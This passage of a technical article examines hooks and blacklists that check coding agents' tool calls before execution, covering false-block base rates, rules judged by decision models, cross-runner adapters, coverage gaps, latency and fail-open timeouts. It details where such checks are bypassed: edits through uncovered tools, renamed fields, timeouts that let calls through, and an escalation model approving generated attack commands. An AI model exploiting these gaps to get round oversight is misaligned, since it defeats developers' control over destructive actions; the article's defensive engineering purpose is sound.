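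Escalation had mixed effects. In the main test it corrected three false blocks, all on commands that copied files between machines. Three cases are too few to establish an improvement (p = 0.25 in the paper's significance test). Another test used 600 commands that a language model wrote when asked to carry out attacks. With no checker, 74.83% of them succeeded in a sandbox. CARE cut this to 37.33% without escalation but only to 52.50% with it, because the model approved many commands that the fixed rules would have stopped. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened partly because the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, both wrote the commands and judged them.

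### False blocks when destructive calls are rare

The hook wrongly blocks 0.91% of harmless commands. In the main test, 40% of commands were dangerous, but the proportion in a developer's ordinary work is surely much lower. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and only one is destructive. The hook would block about 91 of the harmless calls and have a 76% chance of stopping the destructive one, so at most one of roughly 92 denials would be justified.

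The table applies the same error rates to different mixtures of calls. The middle row is Liu and colleagues' example, and the other rows use the same arithmetic.

| Destructive calls per 10,000 | Correct denials | Misses | False blocks | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,007 (as in the test) | 3,042 | 965 | 55 | 98% |
| 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.76 on average | 0.24 on average | 91 | under 1% |

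The checker is equally accurate in every row, but the proportion of destructive calls changes, and so does the chance that a denied call is destructive. Statisticians call this the *base-rate* problem, and it affects any test for something rare.

The harm from the 91 false blocks depends on whether the agent can take a safer route. If so, it loses a little time, but otherwise the task may fail. Liu and colleagues measured this effect with 300 harmless tasks, giving an agent up to five turns on each. The agent completed 65.33% of the tasks both without a checker and with CARE, which issued four denials in all. With Granite Guardian, which issued 529 denials, completion fell to 49.33%.

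The figure of 91 is an illustration and may be far from what a team would see, because it rests on three errors among 329 commands. A standard 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, or 30 to 260 false blocks in 10,000 calls. The regular expressions made no errors on those 329 commands, but that result is also consistent with dozens of false blocks in 10,000 calls.

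Real traffic may also differ from the test set. Coding agents mostly repeat the same few commands. If those never trigger a rule, there will be fewer false blocks than calculated. If a routine cleanup does trigger one, the false blocks will cluster, and a single exception may remove them all. When Liu and colleagues tried other collections of commands, the false-positive rate rose to between 8% and 13%. They had made this test hard by drawing the safe commands from a pool in which nearly a third were meant to look dangerous. At those rates, 10,000 calls would produce between 800 and 1,300 false blocks.

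A team can measure its own rate of false denials by running the hook for a week without enforcing its verdicts and reviewing the calls it would have denied. The rate of misses is much harder to measure because few of the calls will be destructive, as with replayed recordings.

### Rules in plain language

A pattern works only if its author foresaw roughly how the command would look. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) studies an alternative in which the rule's author describes the forbidden action in English and a *decision model* estimates whether a tool call fits that description. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a set of questions, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. The first decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, appeared in September 2026.

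In the study, each request contained one tool call and 27 rules, and the model returned a probability for every rule. Ordinary code would turn these probabilities into a verdict. Beno counted a rule as matching if its probability was 0.5 or above, and his main results concern the 23 rules meant to block a call or refer it to a person. One of these rules covers the hard reset and is defined, in essence, as discarding uncommitted changes or stashes, which are edits that Git has set aside for later.

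The test cases were 2,643 synthetic tool calls in 106 groups, each built around a scenario such as cleaning up a repository or deploying to production. They included shell commands, file edits and requests to outside services. Many harmless calls, such as a dry run, a move to the trash, or a deletion command quoted in a note, closely resembled dangerous ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 wrote and labelled the cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. Beno set aside 1,108 cases for the final test.

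He then compared two versions of each rule, one with only the definition and one that also marked the rule's boundaries with examples it covers and counterexamples it doesn't. For the hard-reset rule, the examples included a reset within a longer command line. The counterexamples included a soft reset, which keeps the developer's edits, and commands that only display changes.

The boundaries improved detection by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points across all 23 models compared, and reduced false positives on 21 of them. Jev 1.14's recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and its false-positive rate, counted separately for each rule, fell from 2.49% to 0.83%.

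The false-alarm rate per rule understates how often calls are interrupted, because each call is checked against 23 rules and a single false alarm interrupts it. Beno also counted how many of 252 harmless actions triggered at least one rule. Jev interrupted 77 of them (30.6%) with definitions alone and 12 (4.8%) with the boundaries added. That is still a high rate for everyday work, although the test included lookalikes and the rules covered much more than deletion, such as sending messages and reading passwords.

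The main advantage over fixed patterns is that one rule can cover the same kind of action across different tools. The rule on permanent deletion applies whether the agent uses a shell command, a database client, a cloud service or a few lines of Python, while a pattern-based blacklist needs separate entries for each. To check whether the models were relying only on familiar words, Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and paths in the examples with general descriptions. Recall changed by half a point or less on the ten strongest models but fell by 2 to 10 points on six weaker ones. Words such as "push" and "reset" stayed in the text, so the models may still have relied on some familiar words.

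Recall also improved for 22 of the 23 models on 320 cases from new scenarios. Jev reached 95.6% recall on these cases, somewhat lower than in the main test, and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions.

The exact figures warrant caution. Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes the policy engine that uses these rules, and he chose Jev for the product after the tests. Models assigned the labels using a rulebook with the same boundaries that the longer rules spell out, so some of the "misses" under the short definitions may be reasonable readings of a vague sentence. That weakens the claim about detection but supports the practical advice, because a vague rule leaves the model to decide what the rule covers.

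A decision model is less consistent than a snapshot. When Beno sent identical requests to two of the models two weeks apart, their recall changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points, even though the model names hadn't changed. The models in the study also run on their providers' servers, so every call leaves the developer's machine, and a reply takes much longer than a local pattern match. Truncating actions longer than 16 KiB to that length lowered recall by 9 to 39 points on 19 of 21 models, although only 20 test cases were that long.

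A team can use both methods by letting the patterns decide the calls they recognise and sending the rest to a model. CARE's results on generated attacks are a reason not to let the model overturn a denial. If the model can only add denials, every call the patterns block stays blocked, but the team gets false blocks from both methods.

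## Applying one policy on several runners

A developer may use Claude Code and Cursor, while a colleague uses Codex. The three runners can share one snapshot and one decision engine, so that nobody has to make every blacklist change three times. Each runner has a thin *adapter* that turns its request into a common record. The engine compares that record with the snapshot, and the adapter turns the verdict into a reply that the runner accepts.

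The adapters contain no rules, and the engine contains no runner-specific code. Adding a rule therefore takes only one change, and when a runner changes its format, only that runner's adapter needs updating.

### A common record

Suppose an agent requests the hard reset from the earlier examples. Shortened for illustration, the request from Claude Code would look like this:

```json
{"hook_event_name": "PreToolUse", "cwd": "/work/shop", "tool_name": "Bash",
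 "tool_input": {"command": "git reset --hard HEAD~1"}}
```

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, would send the same call in a different form:

```json
{"sessionId": "s-81", "cwd": "/work/shop", "toolName": "bash",
 "toolArgs": "{\"command\": \"git reset --hard HEAD~1\"}"}
```

Apart from the runner's name, both adapters would produce the same record:

```json
{"runner": "copilot-cli", "tool": "shell", "text": "git reset --hard HEAD~1",
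 "cwd": "/work/shop", "repository": "shop", "agent": "main"}
```

| Common field | From Claude Code | From Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| `tool` | `tool_name`, here `Bash` | `toolName`, here `bash` |
| `text` | `command` inside `tool_input` | `command` inside `toolArgs` |
| `cwd` (working directory) | `cwd` | `cwd` |
| `repository` | looked up from `cwd` | looked up from `cwd` |
| `agent` | `agent_id`, or `main` if absent | `agentId`, or `main` if absent |

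In GitHub's tutorial *Using hooks with Copilot CLI for predictable, policy-compliant execution*, Copilot's `toolArgs` field holds JSON written as a string, so the adapter has to parse the request and then parse this field. GitHub's reference manual leaves the field's type open, so it is safer for the adapter to accept an object too. Neither runner's request names the repository, but the adapter can use Git to find which repository contains the working directory. The exception for scratch repositories then works on both runners.

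Codex edits files with a tool named `apply_patch`. Its input is a patch, a text that can change or delete several files at once, so the adapter should extract every path and produce one record for each. OpenAI's *Hooks* puts the patch in `tool_input.command`, but an example from agent-hooks-bridge, another adapter project, has it in `tool_input.patch`. An adapter that reads the wrong field finds no paths, so the blacklist has nothing to compare and allows the edit. The adapter should therefore report a missing field as a fault instead of passing on an empty record.

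### What five runners send

The next table compares the input side of five runners. It draws on the reference manuals from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, as well as Cursor's *Hooks* and Mistral's *Hooks*, the latter covering Mistral's runner, Vibe. These products change monthly, so each row includes the date of its documentation. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

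| Runner | Event | Tools covered | Main fields | Subagents | Who can install or disable the hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (7 Nov 2026) | `PreToolUse` | All, except the call that ends a conversation | `tool_name`, `tool_input`, `cwd` | Covered; extra fields identify the subagent | Users, projects, plugins and administrators can install. Only managed settings can disable an administrator's hook. |
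| Codex (26 May 2026) | `PreToolUse` | Simple shell commands, `apply_patch` and MCP tools, but not web search | `tool_name`, `tool_input`, `cwd`, `turn_id` | Covered, according to Vaughan (below) | The same four can install. Users cannot disable an administrator's hook in the hook browser. |
| Cursor (4 Sep 2026) | `preToolUse` | All | `tool_name`, `tool_input`, `cwd`, `user_email` | A separate hook can stop a subagent from starting; test the calls it makes | The same four can install, as can a team dashboard. The administrator's file is in a system folder. |
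| Copilot CLI (25 Nov 2026; fields 26 Aug) | `preToolUse` or `PreToolUse` | All | `toolName`, `toolArgs`, `cwd`, or names like Claude Code's | Covered; extra fields identify the subagent | The same four can install. Users cannot disable an administrator's policy hook. |
| Mistral Vibe (1 Dec 2026) | `pre_tool` | All, with a separate tool for background commands | `tool_name`, `tool_input`, `cwd` | Covered; they inherit the parent's hooks | Users, trusted projects and plugins can install. A project's hook replaces a user's hook of the same name. |

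The entry on Codex's subagents comes from Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex and reports that hooks fire for every tool a subagent calls. OpenAI describes the interception of Codex's newer shell mechanism as incomplete. No adapter can close this gap, because an adapter has nothing to translate when the runner doesn't call the hook.

Even runners that appear to cover the same tools name them differently. A tool named `create_issue` on an MCP server named `linear` would appear as `mcp__linear__create_issue` in Claude Code and Codex, `mcp_linear.create_issue` in Vibe, and `MCP:create_issue` in Cursor. Cursor's version omits the server, so a filter on that name can't distinguish between tools with the same name on different servers.

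Some runners have moved towards Claude Code's format. Copilot CLI sends fields and tool names like Claude Code's if the event name in its configuration begins with a capital letter. It also reads hooks from a repository's Claude Code settings. Cursor can load Claude Code's hooks, but Mistral's Vibe does not run the hooks in Claude Code plugins.

### One script on ten runners

Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* is a working example of the adapter design. Magpie is a framework for agents that help maintain software projects, and by 23 November 2026 *agent-guard* supported ten runners, including Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI and Kiro. Several of its rules are more about etiquette and confidentiality than protecting data. One stops an agent from notifying maintainers who aren't part of a discussion, and another keeps the identifiers of undisclosed security flaws out of public proposals. A rule closer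 to a destructive-action blacklist refuses a forced push of a branch with no new commits, because GitHub would close the proposed change attached to it.

A single function, `dispatch()`, makes every decision. The adapters deal with differences like these:

| Runner | Shell tool | Location of the command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Bash` | `tool_input.command` |
| Kiro | `execute_bash` | `tool_input.command` |
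| Grok Build | `run_terminal_command` | `toolInput.command` |
| Antigravity | `run_command` | `toolCall.args.CommandLine` |

Some differences go beyond names. Antigravity starts the hook in the folder that contains the hook's configuration, so the adapter has to work out where the command will run before it can check the state of the Git repository. OpenCode and Pi use small extensions inside the runner that send the command and its folder to the shared script. Junie's request looks like Claude Code's, but Junie ignores a denial in Claude Code's format, so it needs its own adapter.

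For a runner without an adapter, the script has two general modes. `--check` returns a verdict without running the command, and `--exec` runs the command only if the rules allow it. Both modes check only the commands that someone has arranged to send through them.

Unlike the design with a compiled snapshot, agent-guard keeps its rules in Python files and looks for them when it runs, so adding a rule requires no new registration in any runner. But it skips any rule file that fails to load, whereas a compiler would have reported the fault before anyone installed the rule.

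Apache Magpie tests `dispatch()` with made-up requests and has also tried the guard in live sessions. Kiro, for example, blocked a commit with a forbidden credit line and allowed one without it. These trials show that the connection between guard and runner works on the versions tested. The guard inspects only shell commands, so the documentation directs Antigravity users to the runner's own permission rules for file, browser and MCP tools.

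### Routing by the shape of the request

An adapter that looks for a tool named `Bash` stops working if the runner's developer renames the tool. omamori, an open-source guard for macOS, avoids this by ignoring the tool's name and checking which fields the request contains. The version from 30 May 2026 recognises `command`, `cmd`, `file_path`, `path` and `url`. If a runner renamed `Bash` to `Terminal` but kept sending a `command` field, omamori would still apply all its command rules.

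If omamori recognises none of the fields, it allows the call and logs an `unknown_tool_fail_open` event. Users can list these events, and a health check shows how many occurred in the last 30 days. Harmless tools for finding files or starting subagents also trigger these events, so a long list doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. A tool that first appears after an update is worth investigating.

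This method would help with Vibe's background commands, which go through a tool named `process_start`. A hook that checks only `bash` misses them, but one that routes by shape could check them if the request has a familiar field. The runner applies its own filter before the hook starts, so the hook has to be registered for every tool and starts even for calls that no rule covers.

Field names can change too. If `command` became `script`, omamori would allow the call and log it, so the protection would depend on someone reading the log. Coverage also varies by runner. The developer has tested the Claude Code, Codex and Cursor hooks end to end. Gemini CLI and Cline get only an outer layer, which intercepts a few programs such as `rm` and `git`.

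### Translating the policy into each runner's own rules

A team can also translate its policy into each runner's built-in permission rules instead of using a shared hook. The runner then enforces the rules itself, with no extra program to start or repair. But a runner may have no equivalent for some of the policy's rules.

TanStack's *Policy*, as of 30 October 2026, describes how an open-source toolkit translates one policy into settings for several runners. A developer lists the commands to allow, refuse or refer to a person, and sets a default for everything else. The toolkit turns the lists into permission rules for Claude Code, command-line flags for Grok Build, and approval and sandbox settings for Codex. If a runner doesn't support a rule, the toolkit skips that rule with a warning and the run continues.

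TanStack does not enforce refusals on Codex or Grok Build when the default is "allow", which is a serious limitation for a blacklist. Both runners keep approving commands automatically and rely on the surrounding sandbox. TanStack recommends Claude Code for refusing individual commands.

The gap on Codex may come more from the translation than from the runner. Codex has a separate rule format that can forbid a command by its opening words, so a translator that wrote rules in that format could probably preserve part of the blacklist. For any runner, a build that translates a blacklist should stop when it has to skip a refusal, because a developer can easily overlook a warning in a log.

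Madatha (2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*. His system, Rel(AI)Build, compiles one description of an agent and its permissions into the formats of seven coding tools. All 237 descriptions in his tests compiled without format errors, but he reports that Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro enforce few or none of the permissions declared in the compiled files.

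Rel(AI)Build adds a command blacklist as a hook on Claude Code and Cursor. The blacklist caught all 20 test strings, but Madatha stresses that he wrote the strings to match its patterns, so the result doesn't measure performance in real work. Codex, OpenCode and Kiro also let a program check a command before it runs, as agent-guard's adapters show. A shared hook could therefore enforce the blacklist on runners where a translated permission file has little effect.

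### Installing the hook everywhere

Each machine needs the snapshot, the script with the engine and adapters, and the setting that makes the runner call the script. If the setting arrives without the script, the runner calls a program that isn't there. This can happen with Codex because an administrator can register a hook in a central file named `requirements.toml`, but the organisation has to deliver the script with its own device-management tools.

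Cursor's enterprise plan sends hooks from a web dashboard and synchronises them every thirty minutes. Copilot CLI reads an administrator's hooks from a system folder, and on Linux and macOS it requires those files to be owned by root. Claude Code and Codex can be set to run only the administrator's hooks, which keeps out hooks from unknown sources but also disables any extra guard a developer has added.

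Codex doesn't run a user's or project's hook until the user has approved its exact definition, and it requires approval again when the definition changes. But the definition may only point to a script, which can change without changing the definition. Apache Magpie's documentation therefore recommends keeping the engine outside the folders that the agent can edit.

Hooks installed on developers' machines may not apply to agents that run in the cloud. GitHub's cloud agent loads hooks from the repository and does not support the administrator's policy hooks. Cursor's cloud agents run project hooks and, on the enterprise plan, centrally managed hooks, but they sometimes start in a read-only environment where no hooks run. A team that uses cloud agents may therefore need another copy of the hook in each repository.

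Central settings can also change which runners are available. According to Visual Studio Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference*, Copilot's enterprise-managed settings disable the editor's Claude and Codex runners. The editor's older Local runner will disappear in February 2027, so teams with hooks there will have to move them.

### Drift between machines

Copies that start out the same tend to diverge, which is known as *drift*. For example, omamori renews its Codex files automatically after an upgrade, but a Cursor user has to merge the new hook settings by hand. Someone who uses both runners and forgets this step will still have the old protection in Cursor.

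Madatha looked for signs of unmanaged copying in 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After allowing for forks, which GitHub records as copies, 10.1% of the configuration files he tracked were exact duplicates of files in other repositories. He presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying, but only 6,145 of the tracked files were for coding agents. The other 24,436, four-fifths of the total, were for GitHub's automation service.

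He found that about 58% of the agent files had never changed after their first commit. Many were new, with a median age of four months compared with 17 for the automation files. Adjusted for age, the agent files still changed less often, with a median of 0.4 commits a month compared with 0.6. Few revisions may mean that a file is neglected or that it needs no changes. The study is only indirect evidence about blacklists, because most of these files hold instructions and general settings.

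To control drift, Rel(AI)Build records a hash of each file it installs and stops an installation if the contents don't match. It protects its list of installed files with a key kept on the same machine. Like the snapshot's hash, this protection detects accidental changes but not deliberate tampering because, as Madatha acknowledges, a program running under the same user account can read the key.

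omamori includes a command that checks whether its hooks and settings are intact, even if someone has edited a hook and left its version line alone. An organisation with several runners could collect such results centrally, along with the versions of each runner, adapter and snapshot. A machine with the right snapshot and an outdated adapter would then stand out.

### Testing which tools the hook covers

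A hook with correct rules can still miss an edit if the agent uses a tool the hook doesn't cover. Markus Eisele describes this happening in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, published on 29 October 2026. He wanted an agent in IBM's Bob Shell to edit source code but leave the application's configuration alone, so he attached a hook to the `write_file` tool. The agent made both requested edits with `apply_diff`, so neither went through the hook. The edits were harmless, and he noticed the gap only when he looked at the list of tool calls.

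Eisele then extended the filter to four editing tools. This time the hook ran but blocked an edit that his policy allowed, because the arguments weren't in the field named in the documentation. He made the script accept several field names. He also made it follow symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere, because a path inside an allowed folder can lead to a protected file. The hook still didn't cover shell commands, which can also change files.

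Coverage also depends on the runner's version, so two colleagues with the same hook can have different coverage. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* that Codex's `apply_patch` edits did not trigger hooks until April 2026. In Claude Code, a filter for `Bash` also covers commands started by the Monitor tool, but only from version 2.1.314, according to Anthropic.

The quickest test is to send the script a sample request and read its reply. GitHub's tutorial does this with one command that the script should allow and one that it should deny. Made-up samples test only the format that the adapter's author expects, so it is better to save real requests from each runner and replay them whenever the adapter changes. Neither test shows that the runner will call the script, which takes a live session:

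1. List every tool the runner offers that can run a command or change data, including background commands and MCP tools.
2. Add a temporary rule that denies a harmless marker, such as an invented word in a command or file name.
3. In a scratch repository, ask the agent to use the marker with each tool. Include creating, editing and deleting a file without the shell.
4. Check the session's list of tool calls, since the agent may have chosen a different tool from the one intended.
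5. Check that the hook logged the right tool and path, and that nothing changed on disk.
6. Repeat the requests through a subagent, and then without the marker to make sure the hook allows ordinary work.

GitHub's tutorial includes a marker rule of this kind, and its example scripts show why the other checks are needed. The scripts apply their rules only to a tool named `bash`, so file edits pass unchecked. The Windows version has the same filter, although GitHub's reference manual lists `powershell` as a separate tool.

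The Bash version also calls its `deny` function for the marker before defining that function. The script would crash, and Copilot CLI treats such a crash as a denial. A tester who checked only whether the command had run would think the rule worked, but the missing log entry would reveal the fault.

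## How much time the hook may take

The runner waits for the hook before it executes a matching tool call, so a slow hook slows the agent. Google's terminal agent, for example, pauses until every matching hook has finished (*Gemini CLI hooks*). Hooks in the same group can run in parallel or one after another (Google's *Hooks reference*), so the agent waits either for the slowest hook or for the total time they all take.

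Delays also add up over a session. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls, one at a time, and the hook checks them all:

- At 5 ms each, the hook adds 1.5 seconds.
- At 800 ms each, it adds 240 seconds, or 4 minutes.

Nobody will notice 1.5 seconds of delay spread over a session. Four minutes of delay may not matter to an agent that works overnight, but a developer watching the screen will see a pause of almost a second before every `git status`, which often takes far less time to run. If the pauses are annoying enough, the developer may uninstall the hook and lose its protection.

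### Where the time goes

| Step | What can make it slow |
|---|---|
| Starting the process | The computer may have to load a language runtime, such as Python or Node.js, as well as the hook |
| Loading the snapshot | A large file, or patterns that the hook must translate before using them |
| Parsing the request | Long input, such as the full text of a file the agent wants to write |
| Matching | Many rules, long commands, or patterns that try many possible matches |
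| Network request, if any | Distance, a busy server, or repeated attempts after a failure |
| Writing the verdict | Usually very little, unless the hook signs or logs the decision first |

A hook can take longer to start than to run its check. cdot65's *Design Decisions* breaks down the time taken by a set of Cursor hooks that send text to Prisma AIRS, a security service from Palo Alto Networks. The hooks check prompts and responses, not tool calls, but they also start a new process each time. The developer first ran them from TypeScript source through `npx`, which finds and runs Node.js packages, and then switched to compiling them to JavaScript in advance.

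| Step | From source, through `npx` | Compiled in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the package | 300 ms | 0 ms |
| Compiling the TypeScript | 1,200 ms | 0 ms |
| Loading modules | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Remote check | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Total | 2,300 ms | 800 ms |

In the first version of the hook, start-up and compilation took 1.7 seconds, almost three times as long as the remote check. Compiling in advance would cut the total delay for 300 runs from 11.5 minutes to 4. The remote check would then account for three-quarters of the delay, so further work on start-up would save much less.

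The hooks' developer gives these round figures without a sample size or a description of the machine. They also describe an ordinary run. A network fault could make the 600 ms much longer, because the library that contacts Prisma AIRS retries failed requests and waits longer before each new attempt.

### Matcher time and total time

Many published timings cover only part of the runner's wait. Emanuel and Gordon's *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6* (dcg) advertises "sub-millisecond latency", and a sample trace in its documentation shows a verdict on `git reset --hard HEAD` after 12.9 microseconds. The trace begins with the keyword test, so it leaves out starting the program and reading the request. Starting even a small native program usually takes many times longer than 12.9 microseconds. The latency claim may well be true of the matcher, but it doesn't measure how long Claude Code or Codex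 will wait.

Liu and colleagues also timed only the checker. CARE took 2.32 ms per command on average, or 0.34 ms with fixed rules alone. Their 22 regular expressions took 0.01 ms, while a language model that judged every command took 45.90 ms. The test server had four Nvidia H100 processors and ran the language model locally. A laptop would probably be slower, and a model on another company's server would add a network delay.

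The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a signed record of what the agent may do. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) timed 1,000 requests in each of several modes. The median was about 53 ms for the cloud service and 174 ms for local evaluation. Because these timings cover different steps, it would be misleading to conclude from them that the remote check is three times as fast.

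But the cloud figure covers only processing on the server, not the network round trip. The local figure includes the time taken to start a Python process. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, attributes the delay to this. A command hook that used the cloud service would also have to start a process. This suggests that Python is slow to start, and that a native local version might easily be faster than both.

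Rule matching may account for only a small part of the time a check takes. In his breakdown of the 53 ms, looking up the agent's record took about 20 ms, evaluating the policy 15 ms, signing the decision 10 ms and handling the web request 8 ms.

Beno's timings for decision models include network time, because he measured each reply from the client that sent the request. With the longer rule descriptions, Jev 1.14 had a median of 120 ms and OpenAI's Decisions service 190 ms. The slowest model, Upstage's Solar Decide, took 6.7 seconds, which would add 34 minutes to a 300-call session. He measured the models from one client and on different dates, so small differences between them mean little.

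The next table compares the figures. Five percent of calls take longer than the 95th percentile (P95), and 1% take longer than the 99th percentile (P99).

| Check | What the timing covers | Typical time | Slow calls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcg | Matcher only, one sample trace | 0.013 ms | Not given | dcg's developers |
| CARE, fixed rules only | Checker on a server | 0.34 ms (mean) | P95 0.91 ms | Liu and colleagues |
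| CARE with escalation | Checker and local language model | 0.24 ms (median), 2.32 ms (mean) | P99 50.61 ms | Liu and colleagues |
| Open Agent Passport, cloud | Server processing, without the network journey | 53–54 ms (median) | P99 71–77 ms | Uchibeke |
| Open Agent Passport, local | Evaluation, including Python start-up | 174 ms (median) | P99 358 ms | Uchibeke |
| Jev 1.14 | Request to a hosted model and its reply | 120 ms (median) | P95 151 ms | Beno |
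| OpenAI Decisions | Request to a hosted model and its reply | 190 ms (median) | P95 351 ms | Beno |
| Prisma AIRS hooks, compiled | Start-up and remote check | About 800 ms | Not given | cdot65 |

Ranking the rows by typical time would be meaningless because they cover different work on different machines. A team can measure its own delay by saving a real request, passing it to the hook command a thousand times, and timing each run from launch to exit. Repeating the test with a program that exits immediately shows how much of the delay comes from starting the process. Both tests are worth running during a large build, when the hook competes for the processor.

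### Why the slowest calls matter

CARE's mean time per command, 2.32 ms, is almost ten times its median because a few slow calls raise it. If the fixed rules took 0.34 ms per command in both versions, the 23 escalations to a language model added about 47 ms each and accounted for 85% of the total time. The other 526 commands finished almost instantly.

Rare delays also become common over a long session. A session of 300 calls has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one call slower than the 99th percentile. This hardly matters with CARE, where the 99th percentile is 51 ms, but ten-second pauses at the same frequency would be a nuisance.

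Slow calls can also make a hosted model unusable. Beno set a limit of three seconds, and 19 of 23 models met it on at least 95% of calls. One that failed, Fastino's GLiDE, had a median of 1.4 seconds but a 95th percentile of 3.5. If a hook using it timed out at three seconds and failed open, more than one call in 20 would run unchecked. A model's speed can also change without any action by the user. Perplexity Decider v1.2 had a median of 2.4 seconds in its launch week and 0.5 seconds two weeks later, with the same rules.

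Wrongly blocking a command can waste more time than checking it. In Liu and colleagues' five-turn test, Granite Guardian took about 19 ms per command, but its many denials raised the average number of turns per task from 1.69 to 2.86. Each extra turn requires another response from the agent's model, which usually takes seconds, so making such a checker a few milliseconds faster would hardly help.

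### Ways to save time

Filters save time by starting the hook only for the commands or tools they match. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that a filter for `rm` commands avoids "the process spawn overhead" when the agent runs `npm test`. Google's *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* also recommends filters for specific tools. But the filter becomes part of the policy. If it matches only `rm`, the hook doesn't run on a hard reset, even though the snapshot contains a rule against it. Adding a rule may then mean changing the filter on every runner, which the shared snapshot was supposed to make unnecessary.

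When the hook has to start, a native program avoids loading Python or Node.js, which is partly why dcg is written in Rust. But a native program needs a separate build for each operating system and type of processor, and dcg's developers publish five. Reviewers also can't read the installed file as they could a script. A team that prefers scripts can still shorten the start-up. Anthropic's PowerShell example for Windows does this with `-NoProfile`, which skips the user's personal start-up settings.

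A resident service keeps running between calls, with the rules already in memory. Prempti, an experimental project that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes, works this way. Its hook sends each tool call through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, to a running copy of the Falco rule engine. The CNCF gives no timings, so it is unclear how much time this saves. The runner may still have to start a small program to pass on the request.

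Claude Code can avoid even that start by sending the request directly to a service over HTTP, or by calling a JavaScript function that a plugin has registered inside Claude Code's own process. The service has to run whenever the agent does and reload the rules when the snapshot changes, and requests may queue when several agents work at once. A function inside the runner needs no separate service, but it works only with that runner, and a fault such as an endless loop could freeze the runner.

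Keyword filtering reduces the hook's work once it is running, but not the time needed to start it. dcg compiles each pattern only when it is first needed, so commands without the right keywords avoid both the compilation and the match. According to the documentation, later invocations reuse the compiled patterns, but this can't apply when the runner starts dcg afresh for each call. Keyword filtering also brings the risk of misses described earlier.

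Bounded matching protects against unusually slow patterns. dcg matches about 85% of its patterns with an engine whose running time grows in proportion to the command's length. The rest need an engine that *backtracks*, or returns to earlier points in the text to try other matches. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the command's length.

dcg accepts this risk because some useful rules are hard to write otherwise. One pattern blocks `git push --force` but allows `--force-with-lease`, a safer form that first checks whether the server's history has changed. To recognise the difference, the pattern has to look ahead at the characters after `--force`. Without backtracking, the author would need a separate exception or a parser that reads each option as a unit.

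A local snapshot removes the network request, but its rules can go out of date during a session, as in Endor Labs' client. If the check has to be remote, the hook can *cache* its answers (store them for reuse). Google recommends caching for resource-intensive work in general. The hook should reuse a verdict only if the command, the folder, the snapshot version and any project state that the rule depends on are all the same.

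Finally, the hook can postpone its record-keeping. The Open Agent Passport writes its audit log after returning the decision, which shortens the agent's wait by about 9 ms. But if the service crashes between the two steps, the log may lack a decision that the runner has already acted on.

### Timeouts and unchecked calls

A timeout limits how long the agent waits for the hook. Gemini CLI's default is 60 seconds, and dcg's suggested settings reduce this to five. dcg also has a 200 ms deadline, after which it abandons any slow analysis and allows the command. With a fail-open hook, a shorter timeout shortens pauses but lets more calls through unchecked.

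Let *p* be the share of calls that exceed the timeout and *n* the number of calls in a session. If the timeouts are independent of one another, the hook finishes in time on every call with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one unchecked call is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of calls exceed the timeout in a 300-call session, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

| Calls that exceed the timeout | Average unchecked calls in 300 | Chance of at least one |
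|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 5% | 15 | Almost 100% |

To keep the chance of an unchecked call in a session below 1%, no more than about one call in 30,000 may time out. A benchmark of 1,000 calls is much too small to establish that. Even if none timed out, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would give each session a 59% chance of an unchecked call.

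Most unchecked calls will be harmless, because most calls are. If timeouts were unrelated to a call's content, a destructive call would have only a 0.1% chance of going unchecked because of one, which is far smaller than the share of dangerous commands that even a good checker misses.

Timeouts are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A long command with a script inside it takes more analysis than a short one, and the script may contain the deletion. A busy machine can also slow a whole run of calls. Such clustering would leave more sessions without timeouts than calculated, but the affected sessions would have several unchecked calls each. A team should therefore look at which calls time out as well as how many.

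A very tight time limit makes a fail-open hook more likely to allow a destructive command. Besides its 200 ms deadline, dcg has a limit for each stage of the check and, according to its documentation, allows the command if any stage exceeds its limit. The limit for pattern matching is 1 ms. An operating system can easily pause a program for longer than that while it runs something else, so dcg could let a destructive command through to avoid a delay that nobody would notice. A limit of 50 ms would add at most 15 seconds to a 300-call session.

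If a hook checks its local patterns before it queries a remote model, a slow reply from the model affects only calls that match no pattern. The hook's own deadline must be shorter than the runner's timeout by enough to cover process startup, which a clock inside the hook can't measure. Otherwise the runner may time out before the hook returns its decision.

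## What happens when the hook fails

A timeout is one of several faults that can leave a tool call without a verdict.

| Failure | Example | What the runner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing program | A mistyped path, or a machine that has the setting but not the script | An error when it tries to start the hook |
| Crash | A bug in the hook's command parser | An error code |
| Timeout | A slow check on a busy machine | Nothing before the deadline |
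| Unreadable snapshot | A half-written file | Whatever the hook's author chose to report |
| Malformed input | A request in a format that the adapter doesn't recognise | Whatever the author chose |
| Unknown tool | A tool that arrived with a runner update | Whatever the author chose |
| Unreachable service | A policy server that is offline | An HTTP error if the runner contacts the server itself, otherwise whatever the author chose |

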